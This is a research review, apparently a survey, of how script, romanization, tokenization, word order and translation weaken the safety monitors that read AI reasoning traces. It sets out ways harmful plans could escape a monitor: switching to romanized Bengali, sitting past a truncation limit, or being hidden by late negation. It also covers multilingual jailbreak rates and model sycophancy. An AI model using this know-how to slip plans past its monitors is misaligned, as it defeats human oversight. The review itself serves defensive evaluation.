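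Qwen3-32B reasoned about the health questions in English, and GPT-5.1 used each trace to judge whether the model had understood the question. Misunderstanding accounted for 69% of the errors in romanized Telugu but only 8% in romanized Hindi. In the remaining Hindi errors, the model seemed to understand the question but still chose the wrong label. Even on questions it had understood in both scripts, the model scored lower in Latin letters (70.9) than in native script (74.8). A monitor could likewise understand a romanized passage and still make the wrong decision.

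Converting every message to native script is not a safe remedy either. When the researchers had GPT-4o convert each romanized message and then reason about it before choosing a label, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64% to 52%. When they did this only for messages the model had first labelled as having too little information, the share rose to 69%. The extra reasoning may have caused some of the change, because the researchers added it along with the conversion.

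### Text that changes script midway

Models also have trouble keeping to one script when writing. For *The Invisible Gap* (November 2026), Sharma, Meesala and colleagues asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to another script in 24 of its Telugu answers, sometimes for whole paragraphs, and once inserted a Russian word. Qwen3.5-35B kept to Latin letters but returned the English answer unchanged in 16 Telugu cases and 19 Kannada ones. GPT-5.5 switched scripts in only two answers, both in Kannada, so stronger models may largely avoid the problem.

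Automatic similarity scores didn't reveal these failures. The researchers used a program that compares the meaning of the English original with that of the rewritten answer. An answer left in English scored a perfect 1.00, while Qwen's genuine romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Answers with whole paragraphs in Telugu script still scored between 0.80 and 0.84. The scores are reasonable measures of meaning, but they don't show whether the text is in the right language or script. If a developer built a test for monitors by having a model romanize English traces, and checked the results only with these scores, some traces might still be in English, and a monitor that can't process romanized Telugu would seem better at it than it is.

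Reasoning traces also mix languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models mix languages most when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese, and generally mix more on harder problems. Given puzzles in Arabic, one model reasoned in a mix of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The mixing is often slight. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the model s1 mostly reasoned in English and quoted phrases from the user's question, though it sometimes switched to Russian for whole sentences before returning to English.

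None of these studies gave a guard a trace that changes script midway, so the effect on monitoring can only be inferred. Short quotations would probably do little harm, since the guards in BanglaShield lost only two or three points of detection when 40% of the words came from another language. A long passage of romanized Bengali is more worrying. If a trace discussed an invoice in English and then planned in romanized Bengali to falsify it, PolyGuard might miss the plan, while Llama Guard might flag a harmless trace that made the same switch.

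A monitor could easily detect a switch from Bengali script to Latin letters and treat the two parts differently. A switch from English to romanized Bengali would be harder to detect, because both use the same letters and romanized Bengali has no fixed spelling. To measure the effect, researchers could take English traces with one harmful passage, match each with a harmless trace, and translate the corresponding passage in both into romanized Bengali.

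## Tokenizers that split some languages into more pieces

Writing Bengali in Latin letters also changes how a tokenizer splits it, so the tokenizer could account for part of the harm that romanization did to guards. Splitting text into more pieces may make a trace too long for the monitor's input, which cuts off the end. Even if the whole trace fits, the monitor may interpret it less well because the words are in fragments. Comparing a trace's token count with the monitor's input limit shows whether it will be cut off, but there is much less evidence that fragmented words make a monitor interpret text less well.

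### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent sequences of characters their own tokens. Developers run it on a sample of text before they train the model:

1. A program splits the sample into words and each word into bytes. The 256 possible bytes form the starting vocabulary.
2. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs within words.
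3. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary.
4. It counts again and keeps merging until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 128,000 tokens or more.

To split new text, the tokenizer starts from bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

Suppose the sample contains the English word "the" 1,000 times and the Greek word και ("and") 10 times. The letters *t* and *h* occur together at least 1,000 times, so they merge early, and *th* soon merges with *e*. A Greek letter takes two bytes, so και starts as six tokens and needs five merges to become one. The two bytes of a letter occur together in many Greek words, so whole letters form fairly early. But the merges that join these letters into και come after those for every English pair that occurs more than 10 times. If the vocabulary fills up first, και remains three tokens.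 In a rarer script, even single letters may stay split into several tokens.

Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that this reliance on frequency serves rare words and low-resource languages poorly. The main alternative, Unigram, also relies on frequency, although it removes unlikely pieces from a vocabulary instead of merging frequent ones.

### Fertility in 25 European languages

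Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on parallel news text, so the content was the same in every language. The table gives the average, lowest and highest fertility across six tokenizers.

| Language | Script | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | Latin | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
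| Polish | Latin | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | 2.33 | 1.86 | 2.84 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Finnish | Latin | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Greek | Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |
| Maltese | Latin | 3.10 | 2.61 | 3.39 |

A non-Latin script doesn't necessarily lead to high fertility. Bulgarian's fertility is close to that of Polish, a related language written in Latin letters. Qwen3's tokenizer, which produces 5.73 tokens per Greek word, raises the Greek average considerably. Without it, the average falls to about 2.6, while Finnish and Maltese stay at 2.9 or above. Ukrainian has higher fertility than Bulgarian, though both use Cyrillic, and Ovcharov suggests this is because tokenizer developers used less Ukrainian text.

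Vocabulary size explains little of why some tokenizers split words into more pieces. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have about 128,000 tokens, but Llama splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces and DeepSeek splits it into eight. Qwen3 has a larger vocabulary but splits the word into nine. Ovcharov attributes this to Qwen and DeepSeek being trained mostly on English and Chinese, which left few tokens for Cyrillic sequences. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, therefore depends partly on developers' choices, and a monitor's fertility in Greek or Ukrainian depends on its base model.

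The six tokenizers ranked in the same order by tokens per word on Ukrainian news and Ukrainian Wikipedia articles, although the counts were 10% to 17% higher on Wikipedia. The order would probably be the same on reasoning traces, but the figures could differ.

### Why fertility misleads for Chinese

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is easiest to interpret when comparing tokenizers on the same language. Comparing it between languages can exaggerate differences in text length, especially for languages like Turkish and Finnish, whose words take many endings.

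Chinese is harder to assess because, like Japanese, it has no spaces between words. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) found 1.82 to 2.40 tokens per Chinese word across six tokenizers, compared with 1.22 to 1.27 in English and 1.37 to 1.68 in French. Many Chinese words consist of two characters, each with its own meaning. A ratio near 2 may therefore only mean that a tokenizer gives each character one token, which is very different from cutting a Ukrainian word into nine fragments.

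An average can also hide how a tokenizer distributes its pieces. Imagine two tokenizers that each turn a list of ten words into 20 tokens. One splits every word in two, while the other keeps eight words whole and splits each of the remaining two into six pieces. Both have a fertility of 2. To tell such cases apart, Nayeem and colleagues propose the single token retention rate, or STRR:

STRR = 100 × (words kept as one token) / (words in the list).

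The first tokenizer scores 0% and the second 80%.

The researchers calculated STRR on 1,000 common words translated between languages. English scored very high, Chinese also scored well, and Hindi scored lowest with every tokenizer. Qwen2.5 had the highest fertility in Chinese, which would make it the worst of the six tokenizers, but it and DeepSeek V3 had the highest STRR. Qwen2.5's developers had evidently given many common Chinese words their own tokens. This fits the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which lost only about a point of F1 when researchers translated English answers into Chinese.

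STRR also has gaps. It counts a word split into two pieces the same as a word split into nine. When computed on a list of common words, it doesn't measure how the tokenizer splits rare ones, such as the name of a poison, that may determine whether a trace is harmful. A list of dictionary forms would also overstate how well the tokenizer handles a language like Turkish, where words usually appear with endings.

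### Text that no longer fits

Every monitor has a limit on how many tokens it can read at once. A window of 4,096 tokens holds

4,096 / 2.29 ≈ 1,789 Greek words

with the most efficient tokenizer in Ovcharov's test, which belongs to Llama 4 Maverick, and

4,096 / 5.73 ≈ 715 Greek words

with Qwen3's. Either tokenizer could fit more than 3,200 English words into the same window. Suppose a model writes a 1,500-word trace in Greek and decides at the thousandth word to falsify an invoice. A monitor with the first tokenizer can read the whole trace. If a monitor with the second keeps only the beginning, it stops before the decision, and no change to its threshold can recover what it never read. In practice the limit comes sooner, because the window must also hold the user's prompt and any instructions to the monitor.

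Large language models usually accept far more than 4,096 tokens, so truncation is mostly a problem for small guards and very long traces. Small guards are attractive because they take little compute to run on everything a model writes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens. It is an encoder, a model that reads the whole input in a single pass and outputs a label without writing any text. The multilingual guard CREST also uses an encoder.

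LeanGuard averaged an F1 of 82.9 on public English safety tests, compared with 82.1 for GuardReasoner-1B, a guard about three times its size that writes out its reasoning before deciding. LeanGuard also needed only about a hundredth of the computation. Na trained the same Llama model with and without the written reasoning, and the scores were 81.35 and 81.42, so the reasoning made almost no difference on these tests.

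According to Na, 512 tokens are enough because most test items are short or have the decisive content near the beginning. Reasoning traces are often long, with the decisive content later on. At that limit, LeanGuard would read only about a sixth of a 3,000-token trace, even in English.

At the fertilities above, 512 tokens hold about 416 words of English but only 224 or 89 words of Greek. Ovcharov did not measure LeanGuard's tokenizer. It comes from ModernBERT, an English model, so it may well split Greek more finely than Llama 4's does. Na leaves moderation in other languages to future work.

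An obvious remedy is to cut a long trace into windows and flag the trace if the guard flags any of them, as Li and colleagues did. But a language with high fertility needs more windows, which adds to the risk of a false alarm. A 1,500-word Greek trace takes 7 windows of 512 tokens with the more efficient tokenizer and 17 with Qwen3's. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of safe windows, independently of one another, the chance of flagging a safe trace is

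1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8% with the first tokenizer and 1 − 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 15.7% with the second.

The guard would be equally accurate on each window in both cases, but one tokenizer would more than double the false positive rate. A developer who uses windows therefore needs to recheck the threshold in each language.

### Does fertility weaken safety training?

A trace that fits in the window might still be harder to understand in fragments. A model may have learned what "poison" means from a single English token that it saw many thousands of times. If the Khmer translation is split into a dozen pieces, each of which also appears in unrelated words, the model has to infer the meaning from their combination. What it learned about safety in English might then not carry over.

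Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, a study of how often models side with a user whose opinion is wrong or harmful. They tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages and on 33 topics, with 150 items per topic in each language. In one item, a user who plans to evade taxes through an offshore company asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

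The models did not write replies. For each item, the researchers prepared one reply that agrees with the user and one that refuses or disagrees, and compared how probable the model found them. A reply of *N* tokens receives the score

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens).

The sycophancy rate is the share of items in which the agreeing reply scores higher. The table gives this rate by resource level. The "zero-shot" group contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

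| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap between the high-resource and zero-shot languages ranges from 11 to 36 percentage points, so resource level clearly matters. It is less clear that safety training failed, because the models may simply be worse at processing the zero-shot languages. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would pick the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the zero-shot rates are fairly close to 50%. The gap is also about as large on neutral topics as on dangerous ones (18 and 20 points for Qwen), which fits this explanation. But guessing can't explain every result, because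 several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Shah and colleagues call fertility a core mediator of the effect, meaning that low resource level raises fertility and high fertility in turn causes sycophancy. A basic test would put both variables in one regression:

sycophancy = a + b × resource level + c × fertility.

If fertility accounts for the effect, *b* should shrink when the regression includes fertility, and *c* should stay positive among languages with the same resource level. The researchers did not test this. They calculated only a rank correlation between fertility and sycophancy for each model, without controlling for resource level. A separate regression includes resource level, language family and script, but not fertility. Its results for script are hard to interpret because 13 of the 18 scripts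 are each used by only one language in the study. The estimate for Khmer script, for example, also reflects Khmer's other properties.

The fertility measurements are also flawed. Shah and colleagues count words by the spaces between them, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, don't put a space after every word, so their measured fertility is inflated. The same is true of Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which are in the high-resource group, so the error could distort the correlation in either direction.

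The sycophancy score may also depend on fertility. If a tokenizer splits each character into several tokens, the later ones are often easy to predict from the first. A reply's average then includes many near-certain tokens, and small differences in how the replies are split could decide which one scores higher. In their study of judges, Zhou and colleagues added up surprise instead of averaging it, but their totals then mostly reflected the number of tokens.

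Shah and colleagues cite Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently, as causal evidence. Neither model was noticeably more sycophantic in the low-resource languages, many of which are Indian, than in the high-resource ones. But the models' developers also used more training data in the languages they targeted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data. The researchers also report that fertility and sycophancy were not linked in these two models, which weakens the claim that one drives the other.

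Finally, the study measured which replies models prefer. A guard trained to label text might respond to fragmented words quite differently.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Better evidence comes from experiments that hold the training text fixed. For *TokEval*, a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, Meister (2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. The main analysis compares 29 tokenizers by how well each model predicts text, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). Measuring per byte keeps a tokenizer from scoring better or worse merely because it produces more tokens.

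In the 31 languages that the models had trained on, higher fertility went with slightly worse prediction. Within a language, fertility one standard deviation above average went with 0.018 more bits per byte, which is about 1.5% of the 1.186 bits per byte that one tokenizer averaged on these languages.

The relationship reversed when Meister scored the models on all 215 languages in the test set, 184 of which were absent from training. Higher fertility in the trained languages now tended to accompany lower (better) bits per byte, with a rank correlation of −0.57. Meister's explanation is that a tokenizer with a narrow vocabulary splits text in an unfamiliar language into bytes or other short pieces, and the model makes cautious predictions. In this account, a tokenizer with a broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble words in the trained languages, and the model makes confident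 but wrong predictions.

The reversal is somewhat uncertain, because the correlation weakened to −0.37 and was no longer statistically significant when Meister measured fertility on web pages instead of the parallel test text. Still, it is a reason not to infer causation from a correlation across languages that a model knows to very different degrees, such as the 38 languages in the sycophancy study. It also suggests that adding tokens for a language may not help a monitor unless its developers also add training text in that language.

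A model that predicts text less well in a language may still understand that language equally well. Meister also tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one in 24 languages, and fertility did not significantly predict their accuracy. The share of characters that a tokenizer split between tokens did predict accuracy, so splitting characters may matter more than splitting words, but the effect was only half a percentage point per standard deviation. The models were too small to do better than chance on a reading-comprehension test, and Meister did not test safety judgments.

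Earlier work leaves little doubt that tokenization affects what models learn. Meister cites a 2025 study by Lesci and others, which showed that a model can assign a string up to 17 times the probability when it is one token instead of two. Meister also cites a 2021 study by Rust and others, in which replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language improved performance on nearly all tasks and languages.

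A comparison within Latin shows that fertility alone is a poor guide to which tokenizer is better. To choose a tokenizer for the Latin model LAMB, McCarthy (2026) tried eight tokenizers with three model designs, four training set-ups and four random starts, 384 runs in total. The task was to find the names of people, places and groups in Latin texts. Every run used the same language and labelled examples, so script, grammar and the amount of text could not explain differences in the results.

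The choice of tokenizer made a large difference, but the best choice depended on the model. A tokenizer designed around Latin word parts did best with the ModernBERT architecture but failed badly with BERT and RoBERTa. The same pattern appeared when the models labelled parts of speech, and McCarthy could not explain it. A property of the tokenizer alone, such as its fertility (the average number of tokens it produces per word), can't account for a ranking that changes with the model.

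McCarthy also compared 15 finished models on the same names. An English version of BERT split the names into the most tokens, more than three per name, yet it scored 66.7 against 61.3 for ModernBERT's smaller version. The two models differ in many other ways, so splitting may still do harm that those differences outweigh. McCarthy suggests that splitting might even help with a name the model has never seen, because the pieces are familiar. The same could be true of an unfamiliar chemical name in a trace.

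### Telling truncation from poor comprehension

Truncation is the established way that these tokenizers make monitors fail. If a trace is longer than the monitor's window and the monitor doesn't read the rest separately, it misses any evidence there. A tokenizer with higher fertility (more tokens per word) fills the window earlier in the text. How often this happens in practice is unknown, because it depends on the windows developers use and on how long traces in other languages are. A developer can test for truncation by placing the same harmful passage near the beginning of some Greek traces and near the end of others. If the monitor misses only the late passages, and catches them with a longer window, truncation is the cause.

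Only correlations support the idea that fragmented words make a monitor misjudge a trace it has read in full. Tokenization can change a model's predictions and its performance on ordinary language tasks, but no one has shown that high fertility makes a monitor miss harm when resource level stays the same. Researchers could test this with Meister's design by training several copies of a guard from scratch on the same text and safety labels, changing only the tokenizer, and comparing their false negative and false positive rates on traces short enough to fit in every copy's context window.

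## Morphology and word order

Where a tokenizer splits a word could matter as much as how many pieces it splits the word into. If a split falls inside the negative suffix of a Turkish verb, a monitor may miss the negation. Experiments on ordinary language tasks suggest that such splits have little effect, but those tasks rarely depend on a single suffix.

Word order is a problem mainly for monitors that classify a trace while the model is still writing it. In Japanese, Korean and Turkish, the verb and its negation usually come at the end of the clause, so a monitor may classify the trace before it reaches them.

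### Do tokens match meaningful parts of words?

Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) ran the broadest test in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*. Their measure, MorphScore, compares the places where a tokenizer splits a word with the boundaries between the word's stem and any prefix or suffix. To find these boundaries, they compared words from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically labelled texts, with their dictionary forms. The longest stretch the two forms share counts as the stem, and the rest as a prefix or suffix. For example, comparing *launched* with *launch* gives *launch* + *ed*.

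Recall is the share of true boundaries where the tokenizer makes a cut. Precision is the share of its cuts that fall on a true boundary. A tokenizer that cuts every word into single letters has perfect recall but poor precision.

The Turkish verb *silmeyeceğim* ("I will not delete") divides into *sil*, *me*, *yeceğ* and *im*, where *me* marks negation. MorphScore treats everything after *sil* as one suffix, so it counts only the first of the three boundaries. The table shows scores for four ways a tokenizer might split the word.

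| Tokens | MorphScore recall | MorphScore precision | Recall on all three boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| sil / me / yeceğ / im | 1/1 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| sil / meyeceğim | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| sil / mey / eceğim | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| silm / eyeceğim | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/3 |

A tokenizer gets a lower MorphScore precision score if it makes the Turkish negative suffix *me* a separate token, but a full score if it leaves the suffix inside *meyeceğim*. MorphScore is therefore a poor guide to whether a tokenizer keeps the negation intact.

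Tokenizers also tend to miss the boundaries that MorphScore ignores. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) tested single-language tokenizers on words with at least three parts. The Hungarian tokenizer split words at 71% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but at only 44% of other boundaries. The figures were 37% and 20% for Finnish, and 33% and 28% for Turkish.

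Arnett and colleagues compared MorphScore, which measures how well tokens align with the meaningful parts of words, with the performance of five model families on seven tasks, including commonsense reasoning and subject-verb agreement. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance when measured by recall, and 0.5% when measured by precision. The relationship was slightly negative, so models did no better when their tokens matched word parts more closely. Over-splitting may be part of the reason. Llama 2's tokenizer makes so many cuts that some are bound to fall in the right place, which gave it the highest recall of the five, 0.56, but a precision of only 0.13.

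The 70 languages don't include Arabic or Hebrew, which form many words by changing the vowels inside a root. They also don't include Chinese, Vietnamese or Thai, which have few prefixes and suffixes.

### Complex words or too little text

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together endings that each carry one piece of meaning, while fusional languages such as Spanish pack several pieces into one ending. Across 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, models predicted text less well in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones, even when the researchers controlled for model size and the number of training tokens.

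Badly placed token boundaries did not cause the performance gap between agglutinative and fusional languages, since tokenizers split words at the stem boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). Inefficient tokenization also explained little of the gap. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens didn't predict performance.

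The third explanation was the amount of training text. If a language needs three times as many bytes as English for the same content, 30 megabytes of its text hold only as much content as 10 megabytes of English. Arnett and Bergen tested models whose developers had adjusted the training data for this. Average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 143.6 in agglutinative languages and 132.6 in fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They conclude that differences in the amount of data, not morphology, explain the gap.

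Poelman and colleagues dispute this. The adjusted models also had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and a different set of languages. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. Perplexity also depends on how a tokenizer divides the text, which makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The remaining 8% difference could be real even though the test didn't detect it.

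They hypothesize that models have more endings to choose from in agglutinative languages. By their measure, in parallel texts from the European Parliament, an average of 2.1 different tokens can follow a given token within a word in English, compared with 7.1 in Finnish.

Even if this is right, it may matter more for writing a trace than for monitoring one. A model writing in Finnish has to generate each word ending, while a monitor only has to interpret the endings already in the trace.

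### Endings that reverse or soften a statement

Average scores could hide the errors that matter most for monitoring. If one test question in fifty depends on a negative ending and a model gets half of those questions wrong, its score falls by only one percentage point. In a trace, overlooking the *me* in *silmeyeceğim* ("I will not delete") would cause a false alarm. The same kind of error could also hide harm, because a monitor would read *izin istemeyeceğim* ("I will not ask for permission") as "I will ask for permission".

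Current models handle negation well when it is a separate word. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, had six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters translate sentences between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Both positive and negative sentences kept their polarity in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English.

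The models also seem to represent negation similarly across these languages. The researchers measured the average difference between a model's internal activations on negative and positive English sentences. Subtracting this difference during translation removed the negation from 77–99% of the negative sentences, depending on the model and the source language. A monitor that understands "not" in English may therefore understand its equivalent in Vietnamese without much extra training. But the test sentences all used separate negative words, so the results may not extend to Turkish, which negates verbs with a suffix.

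Negative prefixes and suffixes can be as easy for a model to read as separate negative words. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) tested BERT-large, an older model, on questions about English passages that contain negation. The model answered 46.9% correctly when the negation was a single word such as "not" and 47.0% when it was part of a word, as in "uncomfortable" or "careless". However, a model can learn each of these English words whole. Turkish can add *me* to almost any verb and follow it with many combinations of endings, so a model will meet negative forms that it has rarely or never seen.

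Models can also mishandle "not" when it is a separate word, at least in moral judgments. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with negative statements such as "They should NOT rob the store", which amounts to endorsing the robbery. Without the "not", they endorsed the action only 29% of the time, which implies that they disagreed about 71% of the time. They mostly disagreed with both versions, either because they ignored the "not" or because they tended to disagree with everything. Commercial models did much better. An LLM judge built on one of the weaker models could make this mistake even in English, where no complex ending is involved.

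Other Turkish endings soften a statement. *Müdür onayladı* means "the manager approved it", while *müdür onaylamış* usually means that the speaker has only heard or inferred that the manager did. A model that writes *onaylamış* and then makes a payment may not have confirmed the approval, and a monitor needs to notice the ending to catch this.

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether people and models choose between these two verb endings based on how much they trust a source. One pair of sentences reported news about the water supply, either from a city text message or from a neighbor, and left the final verb blank. Among the answers from 75 native speakers that used one of the two endings, 68% used the firmer one when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it was doubtful.

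Ten models then chose between the two endings in a multiple-choice version. The firmer ending counted as correct for trustworthy sources and the softer one for doubtful sources. Nine models scored between 50% and 58%, and the tenth gave almost no usable answers. Guessing would score about 50%, but the native speakers' answers would also score only 58% by this standard.

It is fairer to compare how much the choice of ending changed with the source. The share of firmer endings differed by 16 percentage points for both the speakers and the best model, a Turkish version of Gemma 2. The difference was 7 points or less for six of the other models, and no model's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the task tested choosing an ending, not understanding one in a trace.

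None of these experiments tested whether a monitor reads Turkish endings correctly. Researchers could test this by comparing how much a monitor's score changes between paired Turkish traces that differ only in the negative ending *me* and between paired English traces that differ only in "not". If the score changes less in Turkish, they could repeat the test in a language such as Vietnamese, which has a separate negative word but, like Turkish, has much less web text than English. A similarly small change in Vietnamese would suggest that the cause is the amount of text rather than the ending.

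### Deciding before the sentence ends

A monitor that waits for the whole trace has the verb wherever it comes in the sentence. A streaming guard instead scores the text after every token so that it can stop the model midway. *PGuard* (2026) gives a typical rule. After token *t*, the guard flags the text for a type of harm if

P(harm | tokens 1 to *t*) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold for that type.

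The Japanese for "I must not delete the audit log" is 監査ログを削除してはいけない. The table adds one token at a time, although real tokenizers may split the sentence differently.

| Newest token | Meaning of the text so far |
|---|---|
| 監査 (*kansa*) | audit |
| ログ (*rogu*) | audit log |
| を (*o*) | the audit log, as the object of a verb still to come |
| 削除 (*sakujo*) | deletion of the audit log |
| して (*shite*) | "delete the audit log", as a casual request, or "delete the audit log and ..." |
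| は (*wa*) | "deleting the audit log ...", with a comment to follow |
| いけない (*ikenai*) | "I must not delete the audit log" |

When the guard reaches *shite* in the Japanese sentence, the text could still be an instruction to delete the log. The next two tokens make it a prohibition. In English, "must not" comes before "delete", so the guard processes the prohibition first.

English also delays some information. "I will delete the" could end with "audit log" or "temporary files", whereas the object comes first in the Japanese sentence. English can put the negation last too, as in "I could delete the log, but I won't". Reasoning traces often contain such reversals, so a streaming guard has to handle them in any language.

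The most likely error is a false alarm, because a flag can stop the model at once, while a guard that hasn't flagged anything keeps reading and can still catch harm when the verb arrives. But raising the threshold to prevent false alarms may cause the guard to miss more harm.

Training may make a guard flag unsafe text later. To label the data for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, its developers had several models continue each text from every token. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they labelled a token unsafe only if the full-text guard flagged at least 85% of the continuations and an LLM judge also found the text so far unsafe. If many continuations of a Japanese sentence end in a negative, the label should stay "safe" until the verb is complete.

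The finished guard also flags an answer only when two tokens in a row seem unsafe. This rule gives little protection in the Japanese example, because *sakujo* and *shite* could be those two tokens. In a language with high fertility, two tokens may not complete a word.

### Streaming guards in Japanese and Korean

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* comes closest to testing this mechanism, since it gives F1 by language for full-text and streaming versions of the guard on the same answers. The table shows how many points lower the streaming version scored than the full-text version in strict mode, for guards of three sizes.

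| Language | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.4 (a gain) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Chinese | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Of the nine languages with separate results, Japanese and Korean lost the most with the smallest and largest guards, as the mechanism would predict. With the middle-sized guard, Spanish lost the most and Japanese lost less than English.

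The results on users' prompts suggest that something besides late verbs, perhaps training, weakens the streaming guard in some languages. The guard reads a prompt to the end before classifying it, so a late verb shouldn't matter. Yet the largest streaming guard's F1 was 7.4 points lower than the full-text version's on Japanese prompts and 10.6 points lower on Chinese ones, although Chinese usually puts the verb before the object. Its F1 was slightly higher on English and Spanish prompts. F1 also combines false alarms with missed harm, while late verbs should mainly cause false alarms.

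The developers separately measured how quickly the guard detects harm. In nearly 86% of 813 answers, the first token it flagged was in the sentence where people judged that the harm began. In about 67% of 569 examples with reasoning traces, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. These results are not broken down by language, so whether late verbs cause errors in traces remains untested.

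Waiting for the end of each sentence before checking it would remove much of the risk, and *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works this way. In its main test, the average answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, only the last one adds a delay, provided each chunk takes at least 36 milliseconds to write. For many reasoning traces, even a longer wait would be acceptable, because the monitor only has to finish before the model acts.

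### A matched test of late negation

German allows a cleaner test of word order than a comparison between Japanese and English, because the positions of the verb and the negation change with the type of clause:

- *Klar ist: Ich lösche das Protokoll nicht.* ("It is clear: I am not deleting the log.")
- *Klar ist, dass ich das Protokoll nicht lösche.* ("It is clear that I am not deleting the log.")

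The two sentences have almost the same words, but *nicht* ("not") comes after both the verb and the object in the one with the colon, and before the verb in the one with *dass* ("that").

Researchers could place many such pairs in otherwise identical traces, run full-text and streaming versions of the same guard on them, and record the streaming score after every token. If late negation causes premature flags, the streaming guard should raise more false alarms on the colon sentences, with scores that peak just before *nicht*, while the full-text guard should raise about as many on both versions. If the full-text guard also raises more false alarms on the colon sentences, the construction itself is probably causing some of the errors.

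Running the guard on the same traces without *nicht* would show whether a threshold high enough to prevent the false alarms also makes it miss real plans to delete the log. Parallel traces in Japanese and Korean could then show whether the effect is larger when the verb comes late as well as the negation.

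## Separating language effects from bad translations in safety tests

Testing a monitor on parallel Japanese and Korean traces means translating them, and a bad translation can look like a weakness of the monitor. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. In a large study from May 2026, more than a third of the model configurations tested were least safe in English. This result complicates the common view that safety fails in languages with little training text, which is based in large part on these refusal tests.

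### The 2023 studies

In 2023, three teams gave chatbots the same harmful requests in several languages, and all three got more unsafe answers outside English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used 520 requests from the AdvBench dataset in English and 12 other languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, which has 315 requests in English and nine other languages. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers for each group of languages.

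| Test | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 35.2 |
| MultiJail, GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| MultiJail, ChatGPT | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |

Later reviews, such as *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), often cite a higher figure of 79% for GPT-4 in low-resource languages. That is the share of requests GPT-4 answered unsafely in at least one of four languages. In any single language, the rate was between 16% and 53%.

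ChatGPT's low-resource average on MultiJail also depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.3% of its answers were unsafe. Swahili and Javanese averaged 8.3%, less than the medium-resource languages.

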